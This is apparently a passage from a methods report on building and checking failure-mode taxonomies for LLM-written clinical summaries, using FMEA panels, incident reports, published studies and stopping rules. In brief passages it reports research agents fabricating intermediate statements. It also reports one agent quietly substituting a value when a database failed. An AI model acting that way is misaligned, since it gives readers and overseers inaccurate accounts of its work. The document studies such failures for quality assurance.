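That estimate is the minimum. It would be about 32 if only five modes came from exactly two physicists, and about 47 if only two modes did. On the lowest estimate, the pooled list covers roughly four-fifths of the failures, which would be a much better result than the hospital teams achieved. Six separate lists should indeed catch more than two lists, and a tool that answers policy questions is a narrower subject than a hospital drug process.

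Missed matches and shared blind spots distort this estimate in the same directions as before, and Chao's formula is designed to give only a lower limit. A compiler can therefore use the calculation as a sign that a list is probably incomplete, but not as proof that it is complete. If every mode had come from at least two physicists, f1 would have been zero and the formula would have added nothing to the 22.

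### Checking the lists against what went wrong

Researchers can also check a panel's list against incident records, which do not depend on what anyone can imagine. Shebl and colleagues looked for each failure on the two antibiotic teams' lists in three years of reports from the same trust. Gilmore and Rowbottom did much the same with two years of reports on lung radiotherapy. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, built a reporting system around an existing list of 23 failure modes at a hospital in Erlangen. Staff reporting an incident saw a button for each listed failure and another to press if none fitted.

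| | Relevant incidents | Of a type on the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 22 | 13 | 59% |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 38 | 25 | 66% |
| Kornek and colleagues | 133 | 91 | 68% |

In an earlier radiotherapy analysis that Gilmore and Rowbottom cite, the list covered 20 of 33 incidents, or 61%. In all four comparisons, the list missed between a third and two-fifths of the incidents, which is striking, but four comparisons from three specialised settings do not establish a constant rate.

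These shares count incidents, so a single common failure can make a list look more complete than it is. Staff in Erlangen reported 68 times that a vulnerable organ was missing from the treatment plan or was incorrectly labelled or outlined, which was a single failure on the list. The list covers only 23 of the other 65 reports. The buttons may also have raised the list's share, since a busy radiographer might choose a roughly suitable failure instead of describing a new one, although a safety officer did review the reports.

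Seven of the nine antibiotic incidents that neither team had anticipated were omitted doses, and the other two were prescriptions for the wrong route. Omitted doses were the most common kind of failure in the hospital's reports, but 14 people who worked with these drugs had not listed them. A consultant who saw the lists afterwards noticed other gaps, including checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age. Shebl and colleagues asked 56 outsiders for comments but received only three replies. Wider feedback might have revealed more gaps.

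The lung radiotherapy team missed different incidents for what looks like a similar reason. Of its 13 unpredicted incidents, six were delays and three concerned appointment times. In two others, staff had not taken weekly images that were due, and in another nobody had told the patient that the aim of treatment had changed. The last was a technical fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable. Gilmore and Rowbottom report that the team had talked mainly about wrong actions, and much less about missed or late ones. They suspect that the scoring encouraged this, because a delay or a missed conversation has no obvious physical harm to score. After reviewing the incidents, they added four failure modes, bringing the list to 40.

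It is unclear whether panels miss mostly trivial failures. The four additions in the lung study had severity scores of only 2 to 4 out of 10. The Erlangen hospital added 16 failure modes after 15 months of reports, and their risk priority numbers did not differ significantly from those of the original 23. Some of the additions were serious, such as applying the wrong treatment plan or outlining the target incorrectly. But Kornek and colleagues scored severity by the worst plausible outcome, which would make almost any failure in radiotherapy seem severe.

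Incident records also have large gaps. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a hospital's reporting system picked up only about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' notes. In another study they cite, voluntary reports caught 1% of prescribing errors. In the lung study, physicists and radiographers filed all 38 reports and doctors filed none. Staff can report only what they notice, and a panel of staff would probably think of the same things. If so, the shares in the table make the panels look better than they are.

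The lists also contained failures that the records did not. Twelve of the 23 failure modes originally listed in Erlangen never appeared in a report. Some may be too rare to turn up in 15 months, and others may happen without anybody noticing. Deleting them for lack of reports would be a mistake, particularly if they are severe. Incident records and published accounts of failures can fill gaps in a panel's list, but they cannot replace the panel.

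### How much of this applies to generated text

Hospital lists describe steps in a process, often in fine detail, while the Geneva taxonomy for discharge summaries has only 14 entries. Any two panels on medical summaries would probably both list omissions and unsupported content, because such broad entries are hard to miss, so their lists would overlap by more than 17 in 50. But broad entries are of limited use, because one called "omission" covers a missing allergy without prompting anyone to look for it. If the panels listed specific failures, such as a dose without its unit or a test result under the wrong date, their lists might well differ as much as the antibiotic teams' did.

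Some of the failures that the hospital panels missed have no counterpart in a text. A summary may arrive late, for example, but that is not a fault in its wording. Nine of the 13 incidents that the lung team failed to predict were delays or appointment problems. Excluding those, the team missed four of 29, a much better result. A panel that considers only the finished text has a smaller and more uniform subject, which should help it.

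However, the hospital teams were listing failures in work they did every day. Few clinicians have comparable experience of a language model's mistakes, and what they learn from one model may not apply to its successor. Shebl and colleagues warn that FMEA results in health care are valid only for a limited time, because guidelines and technology change. A list of model failures could go out of date faster than a list of failures in giving a drug that hospitals have used for decades.

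Of the lists here, only the physicists' are about a language model, and they describe a planned tool rather than texts that anyone had read. A simple, direct test would be to ask two separate panels to list the failures of the same kind of summary, compare the lists, and check which failures appear in a large sample that neither panel has seen. Until someone does this, a figure such as 56% is a reason to expect substantial gaps, but it can't show exactly how large they are.

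The tendency to overlook omissions is the finding most likely to carry over to generated text, because it seems to come from how people imagine failure rather than from anything specific to antibiotics or radiotherapy. When people are asked what could go wrong, they picture somebody doing the wrong thing. Gilmore and Rowbottom propose going through the process and asking what ensures that each step takes place. The equivalent for a generated summary is to go through everything the next doctor needs to know and ask how a reader would notice if it were missing.

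## Published failure reports as a source and as a check

Published reports describe failures that a panel may not have thought of. The panel can use them as a source by reading them first and adding the failures it finds to its list. Alternatively, the organisers can use them as a check by holding them back until the panel has finished, then seeing whether each reported failure fits somewhere on the list. The same report cannot serve both purposes for one version of the list.

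### Reading first or holding back

In two of the emergency department summaries that Williams and colleagues studied, GPT-4 presented an interim plan as the final one. One summary listed laboratory tests and psychiatric recommendations to follow up, although the final plan recorded that the patient was safe to go home. A panel that has read this study will probably have an entry for superseded plans, so finding the failure on its list shows only that somebody copied it. If the panel has not read the study, checking its list for the failure is informative whether or not it is there. Across many reported failures that the panel has not read about, the share on its list is an estimate of the list's coverage. Incident reports served the same purpose for the hospital panels.

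Reading first may also make panel members less independent. Six people who have read the same review article will tend to start from its categories, and their lists will overlap for that reason alone, which distorts estimates of missing failures as shared training does. It is less clear whether reading makes people think of fewer failures. Van Miltenburg and colleagues' warning about expectations also applies to those formed by reading, and they suggest registering expectations in advance, but this is advice, not an experimental result. Reading could also give people new ideas.

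Compilers can avoid most of this problem by working in a set order. Panel members first write their lists alone. The compilers then compare the published failures with the pooled list and record the share that fits before adding the failures that don't. They can't use the same papers to measure the enlarged list's coverage, because it now includes all the failures in them. For that they need unused papers, so they can set some aside at random before they start or wait for new ones, which would also show whether the list still fits newer models.

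Reviewers of qualitative research already draw themes from one set of publications and check them against another. *“Best fit” framework synthesis* (Carroll, Booth and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that does this with two separate searches, and tries it on employees' views of programmes to help them stop smoking. One search, for theories of behaviour, found 433 publications, five of which supplied a list of themes. The other found 748 and led to 15 studies of what employees had said. Two reviewers independently coded these studies against the list and added themes for anything that did not fit, such as whether employers enforced their own smoking rules.

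*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar check outside medicine, on text in which six models reasoned about security flaws in computer code. The researchers had a taxonomy of eight kinds of reasoning error. They gave three judge models 3,000 of these texts and asked them to describe anything wrong, without showing them the taxonomy. The judges produced 324 different labels, and 313 of them (97%) fitted one of the eight kinds.

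A share this high is easy to reach with broad categories, so compilers should count a failure as covered only if the category's definition would have led a reader to notice it.

### From search to stopping rule

The search has to be wide, because authors seldom mention failures in their titles. Carroll and colleagues searched for studies of workplace health promotion in general, in case a relevant study did not mention smoking in its title or abstract. Reference lists help too. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* includes 25 studies from 281 search results and five more found by following up references.

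Compilers who only want to establish that a failure exists can use a paper that mentions it in passing, because one clear example is enough. To estimate how common the failure is, they need studies that sampled texts and checked them systematically. In the same scoping review, two people separately screened every title and abstract and kept any study they disagreed on for a full reading. This rule is also useful when searching for failures, since an unusual one may appear in a paper that seems only marginally relevant.

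The compilers should then copy each description of a failure word for word, because reports can use the same label for different failures. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that called a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, "severe" when it was "moderate", and classes this as a hallucination. Under the definitions that Williams and colleagues used, it would be an inaccuracy, because the correct value was in the source. A compiler who had noted only "hallucination" would file it with invented diagnoses, but the original wording shows that the model changed the severity of a real one.

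*A worked example of "best fit" framework synthesis*, an earlier use of the method, took quotations and findings only from the results sections of papers. The same restriction is useful here because authors often speculate in the discussion section about what else might go wrong. A speculation can go on the list as a suggestion, but it should not count in a check because it is not a reported failure.

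Two people then separately map each extract to an entry on the list or mark it as unplaced. They should leave an extract unplaced even when they are tempted to force it into an entry that nearly fits. For example, if a list has one entry for wrong diagnoses and another for wrong doses, the interim plan from the emergency department belongs under neither. The unplaced extracts are the most useful product of the exercise because they show what the list is missing. Some will turn out to match existing entries under other names, which the compilers can sort out when they merge duplicates.

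Few teams can read everything, so they need a rule for when to stop. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, offer one for interviews. The researcher counts the distinct themes in the first four interviews, then counts the new themes in the next two and divides by the first count. The window of two moves forward one interview at a time until the share is 5% or less. In their invented example, the first four interviews produce 17, 8, 5 and 7 new themes, a base of 37:

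| Interviews | New themes | Share of the base |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 19% |
| 6 and 7 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 11% |
| 7 and 8 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3% |

The researcher stops after the eighth interview. A literature check works the same way, with papers instead of interviews and kinds of failure instead of themes.

Guest and colleagues tested the rule on three real sets of 40 to 60 interviews, drawing 10,000 random samples from each. When the rule indicated saturation, the typical sample had produced 78 to 83% of the themes in two of the sets, but only 62 to 71% in the third, where the interviewees differed more from each other. Waiting until a window contained no new themes raised these figures to 87 to 90% in the first two sets and 69 to 76% in the third. Even these figures are optimistic estimates of coverage, because the total excludes themes that no interviewee raised.

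Papers differ much more than interviews that use the same questions. A compiler who starts with eight papers on radiology reports may stop finding new failures, then find several in the first paper on letters to patients. Reading the papers in random order would help, and so would a stricter rule for when to stop. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a simple one, in which researchers analyse an initial sample of, say, ten and stop only when a set number more, perhaps three, add nothing new.

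A single study may also be too small to show every kind of failure, however carefully its reviewers worked. The table of GPT-4's errors that Williams and colleagues published contains 122 errors in 37 subtypes, and 18 of the subtypes occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool in statistics, takes the share of items that are the only one of their type as the chance that the next item will be of a new type. Here this gives:

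18 / 122 ≈ 15%

About one in seven further errors would therefore have needed a new row. The calculation is rough because the subtypes are very narrow (a missing bedside ultrasound has its own row) and errors in the same summary are not independent. But it suggests that reading one good study of 100 summaries still leaves many types of error to find.

### A thin and uneven literature

There is little published material. For their 2026 narrative review from Geneva, Bednarczyk and colleagues retrieved 144 studies from PubMed and included 32, of which only 16 had analysed failures. Only one study explicitly analysed the risk to patients. It used risk matrices, which usually combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Someone compiling a taxonomy could read the 16 papers in a week or two, but their definitions vary so widely that adding up their error counts makes little sense, and the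 individual examples are more useful than the totals.

The share of studies with a failure analysis was higher than in the group's earlier scoping review, which covered publications up to June 2024 and found such an analysis in six of 30 studies. Researchers may have started to take failures more seriously, but the two reviews also searched different sources. The earlier one included two computing databases, and a third of its studies came from engineering journals, where authors may be more interested in benchmark scores than in what went wrong for a patient.

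Outside medicine, the best evidence of under-reporting comes from researchers who tried to build a taxonomy from publications and had to give up. Van Miltenburg and colleagues planned to collect the errors described at conferences on text generation. They went through three conferences, five years apart, and picked out the papers whose main contributions included a system that produces text:

| Conference year | Papers presenting a system | Mentioned any output error | Analysed errors |
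|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| 2015 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 2020 | 35 | 19 | 4 |

Only five of the 71 papers contained an error analysis, and 42 mentioned no errors at all. Most of the mentions were superficial. Van Miltenburg and colleagues partly blame page limits and the ease of getting a paper accepted without an error analysis. The papers predate today's language models, and reporting was improving by 2020, so the exact share is out of date, but the incentives have probably changed less. A failure absent from the literature may be rare, or the people who saw it may not have reported it.

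The medical studies also concentrate on a few tasks. Of the 30 in the scoping review, 17 involved summarising radiology reports, 15 used the same series of databases of mostly intensive-care records, and 26 were in English. Only four involved writing for patients, two of them for patients alone. A list built from these studies could cover missed findings in chest X-rays thoroughly but omit explanations that a frightened patient would misread. This gap also makes the studies less useful as a check, because covering every failure in the radiology papers would be little reason to trust a panel's list for patient letters.

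### Old rates, familiar failures

Error rates go out of date quickly. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* reported that 42% of summaries by the June 2023 version of GPT-4 contained hallucinations and 47% omitted relevant information. The preprint appeared in April 2024 and the journal article in June 2025, when that version was already two years old.

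A study of hospital course summaries, the parts of discharge summaries that recount the patient's stay, appeared in *JAMA Network Open* on 8 May 2026. Its researchers built an AI agent to draft the summaries and piloted it at Stanford's hospital the previous summer (Stanford University, 2026). *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) had introduced the system, which writes a draft from the patient's history and latest note, revises it against the earlier notes in order, and adds citations. In the pilot, it ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

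| | Emergency department | Hospital course |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One note with identifying details removed | Admission history and daily notes |
| Who looked for errors | Two trainee emergency doctors per summary | Physicians using the drafts |
| Summaries assessed | 100 | 100 |
| With hallucinations | 42% | 2% |
| With omissions | 47% | 25% |
| With inaccuracies | 10% | 20% |

Newer models and the multi-step method probably explain part of the fall in hallucinations, but the designs are too different to show how much. Many of GPT-4's hallucinations were guesses at the removed details, a problem specific to that experiment. Others were standard advice that was absent from the note but often appropriate, such as when to return to the emergency department. Excluding both kinds raised the share of error-free summaries from 33% to 47%.

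The Stanford physicians also chose whether to give feedback, and did so for 88 of the 219 final drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they did not use. If they rejected some drafts because of errors, the worst drafts are underrepresented in the feedback. A physician reading a draft at the end of a shift will also probably notice less than two reviewers who work through every section. The higher rate of inaccuracies at Stanford therefore doesn't prove that models got worse, nor does the lower rate of hallucinations measure how much they improved.

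The kinds of failure have changed less than the rates. Both studies found invented, missing and inaccurate information, and those three categories would have been enough for either, partly because both sets of researchers asked about them. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), from the same university as the emergency department study, used them as well. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend extending existing taxonomies as one of three ways to make a new one. Doing so saves effort and makes studies easier to compare. But if ten papers use the same three categories, their agreement doesn't show that there are only three kinds of failure. Reusing categories also makes a stopping rule trigger too early, because each new paper appears to add nothing.

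Comments from the physicians who read the texts can help avoid this problem. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, most of the omissions at Stanford were of three types. Some summaries left out plans for stable chronic conditions, some did not fully convey diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses, and some mentioned a detail but gave it too little emphasis.

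Only the missing plans are plainly omissions. A summary that states a probable diagnosis as fact may include every finding in the notes and still mislead the next doctor about how certain the diagnosis was. A detail given too little emphasis is still in the text. A panel that defined omission as missing information would need two more entries, one for overstated certainty and one for too little emphasis, but the headline figure of 25% does not show this. The physicians in the study of chart summaries, who provided 147 sets of comments, also complained of confusing information, which fits none of the usual three categories unless the text is also false or incomplete.

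### Reports from everyday use

People who use a tool every day see far more of its text than researchers can review in a study, but they report little of what they see. *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice* describes another Stanford pilot, in which 26 clinicians generated 783 chart summaries in two months and commented on only 124 (16%). The other 659 may also contain errors that the clinicians didn't notice or were too busy to report.

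*Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) analysed 2,267 passages from 162 threads about AI scribes, posted from 2023 to 2025 in four Reddit communities for clinicians. One contributor reported that their scribe often confused male and female patients, so the whole note needed checking for "he" and "she". Others described too much detail in the history of the illness, and a "concise" setting that produced broken sentences. A study that asked only about inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions could easily have missed the last two problems.

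Many of the complaints are about crashes, slow software, lost recordings and the nuisance of copying notes into the patient's record, rather than about the text. A lost recording may well explain why a note is missing something, but it is a cause of the omission, not a type of error in the text. Atiku and colleagues had good reason to keep these complaints because they were interested in how such conditions lead to errors, but someone compiling failure modes would have to filter them out.

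The posts have weaknesses as a check. Atiku and colleagues could not verify that the contributors were clinicians or that the events happened. Their software kept a passage only if it matched a prepared vocabulary for nine kinds of failure, for remedies such as editing, or for stages of the work. It could keep a passage about a new kind of failure if the passage also mentioned correcting the note, but it would probably discard one that described the failure in unexpected words. To protect contributors, the researchers paraphrased or blended the quotations, so someone compiling a taxonomy cannot recover the original wording. The main weakness, which hospital incident reports share, is that people can report only the failures they notice. A doctor can easily see a wrong pronoun in a note but may not notice that the scribe left out a symptom.

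Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, cover many fields besides medicine and draw heavily on press reports. A failure usually gets in only after somebody has noticed harm or embarrassment, linked it to AI and made it public. This favours dramatic cases, such as a lawyer citing invented judgments in court. Newspapers won't report a missing allergy that a pharmacist spots before the patient takes a tablet. Press reports also tend to describe the effect at length and the faulty text briefly, if at all, so it is difficult to tell exactly what was wrong with the text.

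A smaller collection shows how much sorting such material can need. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) assembles 50 incidents that it classes as failures of language models in use. Thirty-six come from public records, including regulators' files, academic papers, companies' own accounts and the press. Among these are a ChatGPT outage and a case in which users' data became visible to other users, neither of which is an error in generated text. Another is the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, accounting software that predated chatbots like ChatGPT by some two decades. The other 14 incidents are composites the researchers built from patterns of failure in companies. A compiler could take ideas for a list from the composites but should leave them out of any check, because they don't record particular events.

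## Separating observable failures from their causes

Some of the raw entries that the compilers collect from panel members and publications do not describe a text, such as the physicists' "limited ability to handle updates" and the lost recordings in the Reddit threads. The compilers can keep an entry if a reviewer who has the text and its source can decide whether the failure is present without knowing how the model works.

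The rule excludes only knowledge of the system that wrote the summaries. A reviewer may still use medical knowledge to recognise that a dose would be dangerous, and needs a copy of the model's instructions to judge whether a summary is too long. If an entry is doubtful, the compilers can give it to two colleagues with a few summaries and the matching records. If either colleague has to ask which software wrote the summaries before deciding whether the entry applies, the entry needs to be reworded or removed.

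### Sorting fourteen raw entries

Here is an invented pool of 14 entries about discharge summaries, with what a reviewer would do to decide on each:

| Raw entry | How a reviewer would decide | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a diagnosis | Look for the diagnosis in the record | Failure mode |
| Adds a drug never given | Check the medication chart | Failure mode |
| Hallucination | Look for the statement in the record | Failure mode, badly named |
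| Leaves out an allergy | Check the allergy page | Failure mode |
| Missing follow-up appointment | Check the bookings | Failure mode |
| Omits pending results | Check which tests are unfinished | Failure mode |
| Wrong dose | Check the prescription | Failure mode |
| Dose unit changed | Check the prescription | Failure mode |
| Wrong date of surgery | Check the operation note | Failure mode |
| States a ruled-out disease as present | Find where the doctors excluded it | Failure mode |
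| Repeats itself | Read the summary | Failure mode |
| Context window too short | Impossible from the text | Cause |
| Training data out of date | Impossible from the text | Cause |
| Delayed treatment | Find out what happened to the patient | Effect |

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. When a patient's record exceeds it, the summary may lack information from the pages that did not fit. A reviewer can see that the information is missing, but can't tell from the gap alone whether the model never received it or received it and left it out.

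Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), in *FAIR-RAG*, point out that a model's own knowledge stops at its training data, which leads to factual inaccuracies. A summary might, for example, include advice from a guideline that has since changed. A reviewer could recognise the advice as outdated, but could not tell from the advice alone whether it came from the model's training data or from an old protocol the hospital had given the model.

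If a patient's treatment is delayed after the summary leaves the hospital, the cause might be a test result omitted from the summary. It might also be a long waiting list, even if the summary has no errors.

Before deleting these three entries, the compilers should ask the people who wrote them what they would expect to see in the text. For the context window, the answer is probably an omission already on the list. For the training data, it could be a new failure mode, such as "follows a superseded guideline". If the panel member who wrote the training data entry had no particular error in mind, eleven entries remain, several of which overlap and will need merging.

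Whether an entry counts as a failure mode can depend on its wording. For example, "missing follow-up appointment" counts if it means that a model's summary of a hospital record leaves out an appointment listed there. It does not count if it means that nobody booked an appointment, because the summary is then accurate and the hospital made the mistake.

### The trouble with "hallucination"

The term "hallucination" describes a kind of text, but it also suggests that the model made something up. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) includes both the text and its cause in one definition, saying that models produce fluent but non-factual statements because they maximise linguistic likelihood rather than truth. A reviewer can check a patient summary against the record to find non-factual statements, but the causal explanation is a theory and may be wrong for a particular summary. For example,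 the hospital's software may have attached a page from another patient's record, and the model may have copied the diagnosis correctly from that page.

Some researchers also use "hallucination" for failures that involve no invention. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of hallucination in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, a study of deep research agents, which plan a search, read web pages and write a report. One kind occurs when the agent has found relevant evidence but makes too little use of it. Another includes ignoring part of the user's request, such as the word "full-time" in a search for jobs. In a discharge summary, the closest equivalents would be omissions, so a hospital that compared its own hallucination rate with one based on this definition could be comparing invented diagnoses with missing ones.

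The entry should therefore stay on the list under another name, such as "unsupported content", with a definition that refers only to the text and its source. Two reviewers can then agree that a diagnosis is unsupported even if they disagree about what causes language models to make such errors.

### Phenotypes, faults and failures

People who study human error drew a similar distinction decades ago. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel borrowed two terms from genetics. The phenotype of an erroneous action is the form an observer can see, and the genotype is whatever in the person's thinking or circumstances caused it. Hollnagel's 1993 list of phenotypes, which Bolton (2017) reproduces, begins with "premature start" (starting an action too early) and "delayed start". An observer with a clock and a copy of the procedure can record a premature start without knowing whether the operator misread a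 dial or was in a hurry. With generated text, the observer checks against the source instead of a procedure.

Computer engineers separate failures from their causes in more detail, using a chain of fault, error and failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) says that a failure occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. Failure modes are the different forms this deviation can take. An error is an incorrect part of the system's state, rather than a mistake in the output, and may or may not lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

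In the earlier example of the omitted penicillin allergy, the fault could be a software setting that skips the allergy page, the error is the incomplete record inside the system, and the failure is the summary without the allergy. If the next patient has no allergies, the same setting does no harm, and Avižienis and colleagues would call the fault dormant. Someone who reads the summaries sees only the failures.

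One system's failure can cause a failure in the next. The omission is a failure of the summarising software, but it is also a cause of the family doctor's mistake in prescribing amoxicillin. An entry is a cause or a failure mode only in relation to a particular text, so the compilers have to decide which text they are classifying before they apply the rule.

### Why causes make poor entries

Often nobody knows what caused a failure. Zhan and colleagues found that commercial research agents often fabricated a final answer even when the earlier steps contained no detectable hallucination. They acknowledge that their method shows where in the process a hallucination arises, but not what inside the model produces it. Some companies also hide parts of the process. Grok's website did not show the planning stage, and the researchers could trace how errors spread in only three of the six agents they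 tested. A doctor who has only a discharge summary and the patient's record usually has even less evidence of the cause.

Causes and failures also don't match one to one. According to Avižienis and colleagues, system failures often turn out on later examination to have come from several faults that existed together. A summary might omit an allergy because the record was long and the hospital had also told the model to keep to one page. If removing either condition would have kept the allergy in the summary, it is arbitrary to call only one of them the cause. A single cause can also produce several failures. If a record is cut off, the summary can omit an allergy and an appointment, and list a drug as current because the note that doctors had stopped it was on one of the lost pages.

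A list that mixes observable failures with their causes miscounts events. Suppose 10 of 100 summaries omit an allergy, and in six of these the record was too long for the model. If reviewers tick both "leaves out an allergy" and "context window too short" whenever they apply, the total is 16 for 10 events. If they may tick only one, some will choose the omission and others the cause, so both counts will be too low and the reviewers will seem to disagree about summaries they read the same way.

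### Repair needs causes

A developer who learns that 10% of summaries omit an allergy still doesn't know what to fix. If the software never passed the allergy page to the model, a better model won't help. This is a serious objection to listing only failures, and it has led a well-known list in computer security to move toward listing causes instead.

OWASP publishes a list of the ten main security risks in web applications. *A00:2021* (2021), the introduction to that year's edition, says that OWASP changed some category names to "focus on the root cause over the symptom". Andrew van der Stock of OWASP told Stone (2021) that a problem such as "sensitive data exposure" stems from many root causes, although people often focus on the symptom. OWASP renamed that category "cryptographic failures", which gives programmers a much better idea of where to look. MITRE, which runs a public catalogue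 of software weaknesses, says that sorting by root cause lets people follow trends, such as how large a problem memory safety is compared with other weaknesses.

Van der Stock's observation that one symptom has many causes can support either classifying by cause or the observability rule, depending on who will use the list. As the psychologist James Reason puts it in his chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, "Different taxonomies serve different purposes". OWASP writes for people who build and test software, who can usually open the program and find the missing encryption. It also had data on about 515,000 applications, sorted into more than 700 types of weakness. Nobody can open a language model and find the line that dropped the allergy, and no comparable collection of established causes exists for generated summaries.

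Research on AI agents is a closer comparison, because an agent leaves a record of its steps. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) describes a tool that is meant to provide "actionable root-cause analysis" rather than only sort errors. It compares a failed run with successful ones to find the step where the agent went wrong, and treats later errors as symptoms. In one run, that was the third step, where the agent chose a link to a 2007 film called *The Chair* when it needed the television series. A developer would learn more from that step than from any mistakes that followed.

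Zhan and colleagues define a root-cause error as the earliest step that led to the wrong final result. They gave each of their six agents 50 short-answer questions, half of them altered to have no correct answer. When an agent failed, software marked the errors in its run, and a language model chose the earliest one that had led to the wrong answer, ignoring any the agent had later corrected. For most agents, a wrong answer frequently followed a fabricated statement in one of the agent's intermediate summaries. In a separate analysis, more than 57% of the errors that triggered others in the Gemini and OpenAI agents came in the first third of the run. A developer could use both findings, for example by checking early summaries before the agent builds on them.

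But a fabricated statement in an intermediate summary is also a failure mode under the observability rule, because a reviewer who has the summary and the web pages behind it can recognise the fabrication without knowing anything about the model. It is a cause only in relation to the final report. When a system writes several texts in turn, reviewers can apply the same list of failure modes to each text and see where an error first appears, which gives developers much of what they want from a root-cause analysis.

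Deciding which early error was responsible is harder than recognising the errors. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses a counterfactual test, in which an error is critical if the run could have succeeded without it. It also instructs the model to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates, so the answer depends partly on this convention. *SIRCA* (2026) warns that studies that examine only each step's influence on the outcome often can't distinguish the step where an error began from the steps that passed it on.

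*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) treats a model's first answer as provisional and makes the model reread the whole run. On the third pass, the model may change its answer only to an earlier step and must support the change with an exact quotation. These precautions suggest that a single reading is unreliable.

In the human checks by Zhan and colleagues, two annotators independently judged about 8,800 small units from 20 runs and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.83. They checked how the software had divided up the runs, whether each step suited the user's request, and whether later errors depended on earlier ones. They did not check the model's final choice of root cause, so the results are good evidence that people can agree on these smaller judgments, but not that they would agree on the cause.

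### Fifteen failure modes put to the test

Vinay, a security researcher at Microsoft, lists 15 failure modes of systems built on language models. The list is a useful test of the rule because Vinay wrote it for engineers. Suppose that a reviewer has the finished text, its source and the instructions or business rules that apply. The 15 modes then fall into three groups:

| Result | Vinay's modes, shortened |
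|---|---|
| Recognisable (4) | Hallucinations and factual inaccuracies; self-contradiction; ignoring the task's constraints; breaking business rules |
| Recognisable after rewording, or in another text (3) | Planning collapse and looping; overconfidence and poor calibration; invalid tool calls |
| Causes (8) | Ambiguous prompts; malicious instructions hidden in the input; lost context; unfamiliar subject matter; conflicting instructions; failure of an outside tool; communication breakdown between agents; cost cutting |

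Someone compiling a taxonomy of observable failures would need to remove some explanations from the first group. For example, Vinay attributes self-contradiction to a lack of consistent memory. The taxonomy would include the self-contradiction but not the explanation.

In the second group, looping may appear in the text as repetition, but a system that stalls and times out produces no text. An invalid tool call, such as a request to a function that doesn't exist, is easy to recognise in the log of calls but can't be seen in a discharge summary.

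A reviewer can recognise overconfidence in a single summary, such as one that states a diagnosis as certain when the doctors only suspected it. Calibration, which is whether a model is right as often as its confidence implies, can only be judged across many answers. The same is true of some kinds of bias. A summary that attributes a woman's chest pain to anxiety may be correct, and a hospital might need hundreds of summaries to notice that the model does this more often for women than for men with similar symptoms. A taxonomy that lists only failures visible in a single text would leave out such patterns, so detecting them requires a separate test on many texts.

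Eight of Vinay's 15 modes are causes, including all five under input and context. Vinay groups the modes by where in the system they arise to make diagnosis easier. This is useful to an engineer, who needs to know that conflicting instructions can derail a model. But someone using the list to check summaries would have to guess whether those eight modes applied.

Vinay's descriptions suggest the guesses would often be wrong. People frequently mistake the results of an ambiguous prompt for bad reasoning, blame the model when an outside tool has failed, and treat unresolved conflicts between instructions as model unreliability. If teams that run these systems make such mistakes, a doctor who sees only the finished text is unlikely to do better.

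### A separate column for causes

Compilers don't have to throw away what they know about causes. FMEA worksheets already give causes a column of their own, and some developers of AI systems do the same. Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *PARIS*, built a system in which 15 specialised AI agents carry out a literature review, from the search to a draft manuscript. They tried it on two topics and listed 21 failures in a table with columns for the observed effect, the root cause and the remedy. Three of the rows, paraphrased, are:

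| Failure | Observed effect | Root cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count drift | Four files gave 114, 117, 125 and 123 included papers | Agents wrote the counts instead of recalculating them | Recalculate from the log of decisions |
| Figure and caption drift | Captions described other plots | Agents made figures separately or before their order was known | Generate captions and numbers with the figures |
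| Outage of an outside database | One quality score was impossible to calculate, and an agent substituted another value | Only one source of reference lists, and no rule for missing data | A fixed penalty for missing data |

Count drift shows why the extra column is useful. A reader could notice the four different numbers, and knowing their cause leads directly to a remedy. In the run on the other topic, the system recalculated the counts at every step, and they stayed consistent across the files from the screening stage. This is encouraging, but that run also used a more capable model, so it isn't a clean test of the remedy. Even there, agents disagreed about whether 13 or 19 studies concerned older chatbots, because they had defined the group differently.

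Even with separate columns, entries can end up in the wrong one. The table lists a database outage and missing access credentials as failures, but both are causes. Entries in the column for observed effects are often closer to failure modes than to effects in the FMEA sense.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) has a similar problem. It lists 18 faults in six families and classifies errors by where they occur and by the mechanism that causes them. Its recurring mechanisms include failed searches, which cause errors in a report, but also unsupported claims, which a reviewer would recognise as a failure mode.

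The main drawback is the work of filling in the column. Cruz and colleagues had written the software themselves, and they went through the complete folders of both runs, including the logs of searches and decisions. A hospital that buys an AI scribe may have no access to such records. Many of its cells would then be empty, and some staff may fill them with guesses. Staff must therefore be allowed to enter "unknown", and they should note the evidence for any cause they enter.

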